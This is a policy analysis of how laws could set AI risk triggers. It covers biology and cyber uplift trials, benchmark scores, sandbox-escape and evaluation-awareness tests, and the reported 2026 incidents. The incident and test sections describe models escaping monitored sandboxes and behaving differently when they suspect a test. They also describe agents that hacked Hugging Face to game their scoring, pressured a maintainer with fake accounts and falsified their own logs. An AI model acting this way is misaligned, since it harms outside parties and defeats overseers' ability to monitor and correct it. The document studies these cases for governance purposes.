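Novices look far more dangerous in tests where they answer questions on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

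AISI found a similar effect for written plans. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also found in internal studies that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding is harder to interpret as uplift, because five people in Active Site's internet group finished the core tasks without AI.

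Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose a project has three independent stages, at which novices succeed 60%, 20% and 50% of the time, so 6% of them finish. If AI raises the first rate to 75% and leaves the others unchanged, 7.5% finish. A trial would need around 4,400 people in each group to detect that difference, but a written test of the first stage alone would easily detect the improvement there.

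The usual explanation for the rest is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots won't remove it, and a regulator need not worry much about models that do well on written tests.

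There is now good reason to doubt that. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong materials, and only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

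The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, where a chatbot should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and answered badly worded questions better. So part of the barrier in 2025 was model quality, which developers have been improving quickly. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, although 17 of the 29 people who had everything right on paper still failed in the laboratory.

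Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills. Active Site's results offer some support for this. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill many biologists would have expected to require a teacher. The organisers had not anticipated such a high rate.

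Users also got less help from the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often scored higher than novices working with AI. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. People will probably get better at using a given model with practice, so its uplift can rise after release even if the developer changes nothing.

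### What developers' own tests add

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices, because they need less help and can recognise bad advice. In tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, PhD-level biologists with access to its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody had to carry out the plans. METR expects hands-on trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success on a new design is hard to define.

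OpenAI has been trying to measure laboratory skill without testing novices. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data, because OpenAI thought that existing tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, might miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. In an earlier study, OpenAI had a model propose improvements to a common procedure and measured the results in a real laboratory. That kind of study can show that a model gives professionals good advice, but not how a novice would do with the same advice.

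An outside company tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model without having people do any of the lab work. The model ran several weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, where it operated the instruments and recovered from its own mistakes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift" on this test. OpenAI can count the steps the model completes but doesn't yet know how many would be cause for concern, and a regulator with the same results wouldn't know either.

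### Cyber tests are easier to score

Cyber tests don't need volunteers. In a typical design, the tester sets up a computer system with a weakness and hides a file inside it. The model passes if it retrieves the file, which a program can check in a second. Collecting 435 attempts takes years of planning in a biology trial, but a cyber tester can run that many overnight, along with another 435 by an older model for comparison.

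If a model breaks into one practice system in 400 of 435 attempts, the tester has a very accurate success rate for that system but knows little about how the model would do against others. To learn how it would do against hospitals in general, the tester needs many different targets that resemble real hospitals, with staff who notice intruders, and those take much longer to build.

Even so, the tests have shown rapid change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, which typically require more than ten years of experience. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that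 when experts tested the model, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on the test ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. A law that blocked models scoring above 90% on ExploitBench would have stopped Astra, but one that blocked models scoring above 50% on ExploitGym would have allowed it. ExploitBench also can no longer measure progress among the most capable models, because a model ten times as capable as Astra would score 100% too.

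### What a falling score means

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

The fall suggests that the removal had some effect, but how large it looks depends on the comparison. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, yet it still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as before and nearly two and a half times as many as its predecessor. If a law had set the limit at 85% of tasks solved, Moonshot's change would have made an illegal model legal.

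It is much less clear that the change made anyone safer, because an attacker can try again. If a model had an 81% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 96% of the time, compared with 99% for a model at 90.5%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model fails some tasks every time, so the effect on safety depends on which tasks those are. A drop of 9.5 points would be a considerable achievement if the model lost the ability to attack power stations, but it would hardly matter if the model lost some obscure tricks that few criminals use.

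The score also doesn't measure who can use the model or under what supervision. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now train a copy on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot monitor how people use it. A downloadable model that scores 81% could easily be more dangerous than one that scores 100% but runs only on its developer's computers, with filters and staff watching for suspicious use.

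Cyber skill is also useful to defenders in a way that skill at making biological viruses is not. An engineer protecting a hospital's booking system and a criminal who wants to hold the hospital to ransom may both ask a model to look for flaws in the system. The engineer may also need a working attack to prove to a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious. OpenAI has tried to separate the two uses by the kind of request. Android Central reports that the public could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocked the creation of attacks and planned to let trusted users do more. This seems a sensible compromise, but it regulates access to the skill, whereas the score measures only the skill itself.

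### From a score to a legal trigger

AI companies currently set most of the thresholds themselves. The US testing framework is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot know what result on a hacking test CAISI would consider too high.

OpenAI rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, and competent evaluators could disagree about whether five systems are "many" or whether a company that installs updates a week late is "hardened".

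In practice, OpenAI relied on judgement. About a month before Astra's release, it announced that, based on its test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical capability. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that the company paused the model at that point. It then strengthened its safeguards and released the model widely. OpenAI set the threshold, decided when the model crossed it and chose the response. Relying on judgement was probably better than waiting for a perfect test, but a court that owed the regulator no deference could find "cannot rule out" a very weak reason for an order.

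Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to write thresholds that last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Among the changes:

- In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began asking for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand.
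- In the same version, it decided that the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level it had first chosen, no longer required stronger safeguards automatically.
- In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.
- In April and July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

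Anthropic changes the thresholds for models it wants to sell, which may make readers suspicious. It can reply that its first thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and that it published each change with a reason. Both points seem fair. But if a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, officials would have had to keep enforcing some triggers that Anthropic itself had abandoned within 13 months.

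None of the current policy's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, although the company's June framework for legislation does. The policy's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons applies to models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. A trial could help determine whether a model meets that threshold, but somebody would still have to decide whether 1.42 times is significant help.

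Tests also become too easy. Biologists with doctorates average 40% to 50% on AISI's biology questions. In 2024 AISI first tested a model that scored higher than they did, and later models have scored far higher. METR points out that companies could once use such tests to show that a model was safe, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to be much help to a terrorist. Once models outscore experts, a high score doesn't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous.

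Results from a laboratory trial stay informative for longer but take longer to produce. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for over a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. It accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. If people could already download the model, the result would come too late for the company to do that.

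The result also depends on the comparison group. Active Site kept its internet group away from AI, but an ordinary internet search now includes AI answers. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with a model already on sale and 20% with a new one. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only a third compared with the model already on sale. If a law forbids any model that doubles success over what is already available, developers could release five models, each raising the success rate by 30% over the last, and multiply success by 3.7 without breaking the law. To address this, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons includes a suggested comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A legislature could also fix a date, though trial organisers would find it harder each year to recreate the internet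 of 2023 for their volunteers.

A legislator who wanted to derive a legal limit from an acceptable level of danger would need to know how uplift in a laboratory affects danger in the world, and would have little to go on except a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records what they would conclude from a future trial. They thought that a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans, so a likelihood of 1% a year, for instance, would become 2%. This is plausible, since an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive. But forecasters had expected 12% of Active Site's internet group and 27% of its AI group to finish, and both figures were far too high.

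### Goals that a committee could follow

Biological uplift partly meets the demand for a goal that can be monitored. A legislature could set a limit such as "no model on sale may triple the share of novices who complete the stand-in task", with a fixed comparison date, a minimum group size and two trials a year. Its committee would get a meaningful figure every six months. The trials could reveal a large jump, but they would miss a doubling from a low base unless they were much larger. The law would have to state whether volunteers use the model with its safeguards on. Active Site switched them off, which is right for measuring what a model can do. To measure the risk from a product, the organisers would keep them on and include people who are good at getting around them.

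A limit on models' cyberattack capability would be simple to monitor but hard to defend as policy, because it would also take the best tools away from defenders. Goals for safeguards and repairs would be better. The legislature could require that skilled testers given 100 hours fail to get a working attack out of the public version of a model, and that developers report how many of the flaws their models discover are fixed within 30 days. Testers could produce both figures every month, and the figures would still be useful after a new model scored 100% on an old test.

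Neither figure would help a regulator assess a downloadable model, because users can remove its safeguards. The regulator would instead have to judge the model by its capability and decide before release, which would somewhat disadvantage defenders who rely on free models.

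## Tests and incidents: whether loss of control can be put on a list

Biological trials and hacking tests measure what a model can do. That isn't enough to assess loss of control, because a model that can break out of its test environment may never try, while a less capable one may try constantly. A law could use evidence of a model's abilities, of how often it tries to escape when nobody has asked it to, or of escapes that have already happened, though records of past escapes include only those that someone noticed.

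### Tests of ability and tendency

On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox when told to, while a monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

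The 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. If those runs count, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The higher figure is closer to a measure of ability alone, and it would matter most if somebody stole the model and trained away its refusals. The lower figure also reflects how often the model refuses. If a statute forbade any model that "escapes in more than 20% of tests", the developer and the regulator would disagree about whether this model was legal, because it exceeds the limit only if refusals are excluded.

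Anthropic tests whether a model tends to reach outside its sandbox without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the test gives a model a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help with the job. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results that Anthropic released in November. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall from 39% is a real improvement on this test, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means almost nothing, since Anthropic would need around 60,000 scenarios for each model to be confident that it wasn't luck.

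These rates depend heavily on what the testers count. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios, so a law against reaching outside would be violated several times as often as a law against using what the model finds there. The rates also depend on how the developer sets up the job. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96% with simple measures, including describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes. A legal test would have to specify those instructions, or a developer could pass by writing better ones for the test than for its customers.

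A tendency is also hard to translate into a level of danger. Siren's scenarios are designed to be tempting. Suppose one ordinary job in 10,000 offers a similar temptation, and a company's agents do 100 million jobs a month. At 3.1%, the company could expect about 310 incidents a month. If the temptation arises in one job in a million, it could expect about three. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often such temptations arise, and without one a legislature can't tell whether 3.1% is too high.

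### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of runs of another test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suppose a law blocks any model that misbehaves in more than 5% of test runs. A model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will observe:

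0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% = 2.2%

The model passes the test easily. It will misbehave in 27% of its ordinary jobs if it suspects a test in only 10% of them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this can happen when a model can both deceive people and recognise an evaluation.

The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, because it may consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as before. Anthropic's own audits give more direct evidence, because investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, they judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the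 model look safer, or by how much.

Testers could judge a model only by the runs in which it showed no sign of suspecting a test. Of 1,000 runs, that would leave 40, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways. In some of them, the model might also have suspected a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, reports that Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in general. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, when the previous best was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)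 conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

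Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to test an excuse a developer might offer, that the model thought it was playing a game. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

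That advice suggests that a regulator setting a legal trigger could count a bad result against a model, whatever the model believed at the time, but shouldn't treat a good result as clearance. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. The rule is harsh on developers, who could never use such tests to prove a model safe and would have to rely on other evidence, such as how well their sandboxes contain it.

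These tests also need a safe place to run. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work. If British law had required those evaluations before every release, companies would have had to wait about two months or release models without them.

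### The Hugging Face break-in

The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was running it on the hacking test ExploitGym with weaker safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had also tried to prevent. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security problem did not know how significant that activity was.

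On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI fixed some of the security holes and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

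METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours they found a way to cheat, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. So they hacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the information could not have improved their scores.

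METR found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% took part. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications looked like small trials, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. A regulator that relied on a company's logs would have to allow for the possibility that agents had falsified them.

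METR had six days on OpenAI's premises, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right to the records wouldn't depend on companies' invitations.

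Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, and it began to stop the tests on 19 July, so a company in that position could argue that it never lost control. But for about two months, OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing. A definition that requires a system to be hard to stop would therefore fit the incident badly. Under the EU Code's wording, the incident counts as loss of control from May, because people could no longer reliably direct the model.

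### Three incidents under three mandates

The break-in is the kind of event critics of short lists have in mind, but it can be compared with other harms from 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

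The other harms involve chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. The courts have not yet ruled.

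The table applies three possible mandates to these cases. Under all three, the regulator may demand records, stop a company's internal tests and block a release, and companies must report what they know within 72 hours. None sets a minimum number of deaths.

| Incident | Biology and cyber only | Biology, cyber and loss of control | General duty to prevent serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, probably from 26 June, on a finding that the model could break into protected systems | Yes, from late May, on a finding that agents had got round the limits on their access | Yes, securely from 11 July, on a finding of harm to another company. Earlier action would need a forecast of serious harm. |
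| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Yes, before a model's release, on a finding that it gives attackers substantial help | The same. People directed the attacks. | Yes, from about September, on a finding that a company's lax controls had contributed to serious harm |
| Deaths and delusions alleged in state lawsuits | No | No, unless a court read "control" very broadly | Yes, once complaints or company records showed a pattern, on a finding that the chatbot had contributed to serious injury and the company had taken too little care |

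Adding loss of control to the list makes a difference only for the break-in, where it would have let the regulator lawfully act about a month earlier. An official with a cyber mandate might have tried to act in May as well, since the agents had exploited a flaw to get online, but that alone is weak evidence of a catastrophic capability. The general duty covers the most incidents, but it would have allowed action on the break-in later than the longer list, because until July the agents had done nothing that most people would call serious harm. A named hazard can allow earlier action than a broad duty if the law treats the escape itself as the problem.

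This timeline holds only if the regulator knew what was happening. If OpenAI's internal team had reported the internet access of 26 May within 72 hours, the regulator would have had 43 days before the break-in. If the first report had followed the alert of 27 June, the regulator would have had 11 days. If the law had required only the company's leaders to report, and only once they understood the problem, the regulator would have heard after Hugging Face did. The wording of the reporting duty could therefore have mattered more than whether loss of control was on the list.

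Even an informed regulator might have let the tests continue, since OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and chose not to stop them. A fixed rule would have served better. For example, if an agent reached the internet against the developer's restrictions, the test would have to stop until the developer had explained how it happened. Such a rule would also halt some harmless tests. If a company ran 1,000 evaluations a month and had to stop 20 of them for a day each, at a cost of $200,000 per test, it would lose $4 million a month, which a large developer could afford.

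Two common features of the bills would have undone all of this. If the regulator could act only on releases, none of the mandates would have stopped a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If it also had to show that more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were likely, as several of the American texts require, it would have struggled to act on any of the three incidents.

Only the general duty would cover the chatbot cases, but it would leave unelected officials to decide how a chatbot should respond to a lonely teenager, how much privacy to give up to detect a crisis, and when a conversation has caused a death rather than preceded it. Tucker would want elected politicians to settle much of that. The states also sued without any AI regulator. Lawsuits come after the injury, but a legislature that wanted earlier protection could write specific rules for chatbots without giving an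 agency power over every serious harm.

### Listing events instead of a concept

Supporters of adding loss of control to the list can now cite incidents with dates, victims and logs. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Incidents have also changed experts' judgements where tests had not. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

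Opponents can answer that these incidents show agents cheating on tests, which is far from a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how often such cheating leads to one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks and finds that the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. Developers' own ratings don't settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes judgements about whether a new model has crossed a threshold as ultimately "a function of vibes", while tentatively agreeing that the risk from misalignment is low.

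The phrase "loss of control" can also be read very broadly or very narrowly. An ambitious official could apply it to a chatbot that encourages a delusion or a shopping agent that ignores its spending limit, since neither is doing what its developer intended, and the list would then exclude very little. A developer could say, as OpenAI might have in July, that nothing is out of control while somebody can still turn it off. If the law simply adds "loss of control" after "biological weapons" and "cyberattacks", the opponents are right that it brings back much of the vagueness the list was meant to remove.

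Legislators can avoid most of this by listing events:

> The Agency may order a developer to stop a test or withhold a model if an AI agent has, without permission, accessed or tried to access a computer system that the system's owner had closed to it, falsified the record of its actions, or continued to act after an order to stop.

The clause covers the Hugging Face agents from May and Mythos 5's attempt on the software project, even though the testers had allowed Mythos 5 onto the internet. It leaves out the chatbots and the shopping agent. Investigators can check each condition against the developer's records and those of victims such as Hugging Face. The clause is in one respect more definite than a limit on biological uplift, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

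It would also catch some trivial behaviour. Claude models reach outside a weakened sandbox so often that officials could receive thousands of reports about agents that had opened the wrong folder. The law could exempt incidents in simulated systems that testers have built for agents to attack, and let officials block a release only when an incident affects outsiders or recurs after the developer has tried to fix the cause. METR, which has called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to a model's training, accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

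A penalty for events would also reward companies that don't look for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A rival that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. The law would need to require a search and punish concealment much more heavily than an escape that the developer finds and discloses.

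A list of events would still miss a model that never broke into anything but deliberately did bad work. An agent that a company uses for safety research could deliberately ignore a flaw in its successor, and the result would look like an ordinary mistake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage of safety research in four models and confirmed none. A regulator would have to rely on tests of whether a model tends to sabotage its work, and a model is most likely to pass these tests when it recognises them.

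## Structural harms, the record of legislatures and public opinion

A list of events can cover an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it doesn't cover cases where every system does what its owner wants and most people still end up worse off.

### Harm without an accident or a culprit

People usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out the incentives that push people towards dangerous choices. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The crash looks like an accident, but engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute this partly to pressure to compare well with rivals. Other engineers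 under the same pressure might have made the same choice.

AI can cause harm even when it works as intended. If AI makes it much easier to track submarines, a country that relies on them to retaliate after a nuclear attack may fear losing them in a first strike and put its missiles on higher alert. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a war, even though each government is only trying to protect itself.

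Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, employers that refuse to use it will lose business to those that adopt it, and armies and newspapers face similar pressure. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but people gradually lose the influence they had because they were needed.

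Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 in tax from wages and £20 from company profits. A strike that halves wages costs it £40, so it has good reason to listen to workers. If AI takes over most jobs and the split becomes £10 from wages and £90 from profits, the same strike costs £5. A few companies could then threaten the government with a far larger loss of revenue by moving abroad than the entire workforce could by striking.

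Kulveit and colleagues think such losses would reinforce one another. Today voters can tax a company that has grown too powerful, and workers can pressure a government that ignores voters. If people lose influence over the economy, politics and culture at about the same time, they may not have enough influence left in any of them to correct the losses. The loss could be permanent, and it could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying an order.

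One objection to the disempowerment argument is that people would still own property and vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to cut pensions. Norway's government has earned enormous sums from oil, and the country is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Many governments that had weaker institutions when the oil money arrived have treated their citizens much worse. Norway's case suggests that disempowerment is avoidable if a country has strong institutions before the money arrives.

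A second objection is that people with obedient AI systems could ask them for help. A worker's assistant could explain that a new law would weaken workers, and a company's assistant could warn its board about the long-term effects of automation. But a company that acted on the warning by itself would still lose customers to its rivals. Governments have solved problems like this before, for example by limiting pollution that no factory would have cut on its own. So the disagreement is largely about whether governments would act while they still depended on their citizens.

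*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a mechanism without estimating its probability, so it is hard to say how much a legislature should spend on prevention. Officials could at least track some early signs, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. A sustained fall in that share would strengthen the argument, and a stable share after years of heavy AI use would weaken it.

### Why a capability test misses these harms

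A regulator with a short list blocks a model because the world is safer without it, but blocking a model can increase concentration of power. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the AI that a country's public services use, and the regulator blocks one company's model. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each then has half the market. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, and that sum rises from about 3,333 to 5,000.

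Structural harms need remedies other than model testing, and each remedy would cost someone money. A government could require its departments to buy from at least five suppliers, which would help new companies but probably raise costs for taxpayers. It could also tax AI profits to subsidise wages, at the expense of shareholders, including pension funds. An official cannot use a test of a model to decide which of these groups should pay.

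The democratic argument for a short list starts with structural harms, which mostly involve large distributive choices. Tucker would leave those choices to elected politicians. Voters who think Parliament has protected shareholders too much can elect a different one.

The argument has limits, because legislatures already delegate some control over economic power. Unelected officials can block mergers worth billions under general laws that require them to protect competition. But legislatures settled that aim long ago, and courts have spent decades working out its meaning. A legislature could treat AI the same way. It could decide, for example, that no company may supply more than 40% of the AI in essential public services, and then leave officials to enforce the limit.

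If Kulveit and colleagues are right, waiting for legislatures to decide is also a problem, because they would become less responsive to citizens as the state needed citizens less. Leaving these harms to elected bodies would then make most sense if those bodies acted early.

### What Congress has passed

Congress has proposed many AI bills since 2023 and passed very few. Members introduced more than 150 in the two years to January 2025, according to Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. For 2023 to 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts one federal law that affects private companies' development or use of AI. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It was still the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal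 AI Legislative Tracker* in August 2026, although the tracker covers only selected topics.

Committees have been much more productive than the full chambers. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*. Supporters hoped to attach several AI measures to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year, but a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, objected, and the measures were left out (Axios, *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024). One of the ten bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law after its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress.

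Much the same thing happened in 2026. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June, so it probably accounts for most of the 11. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse.

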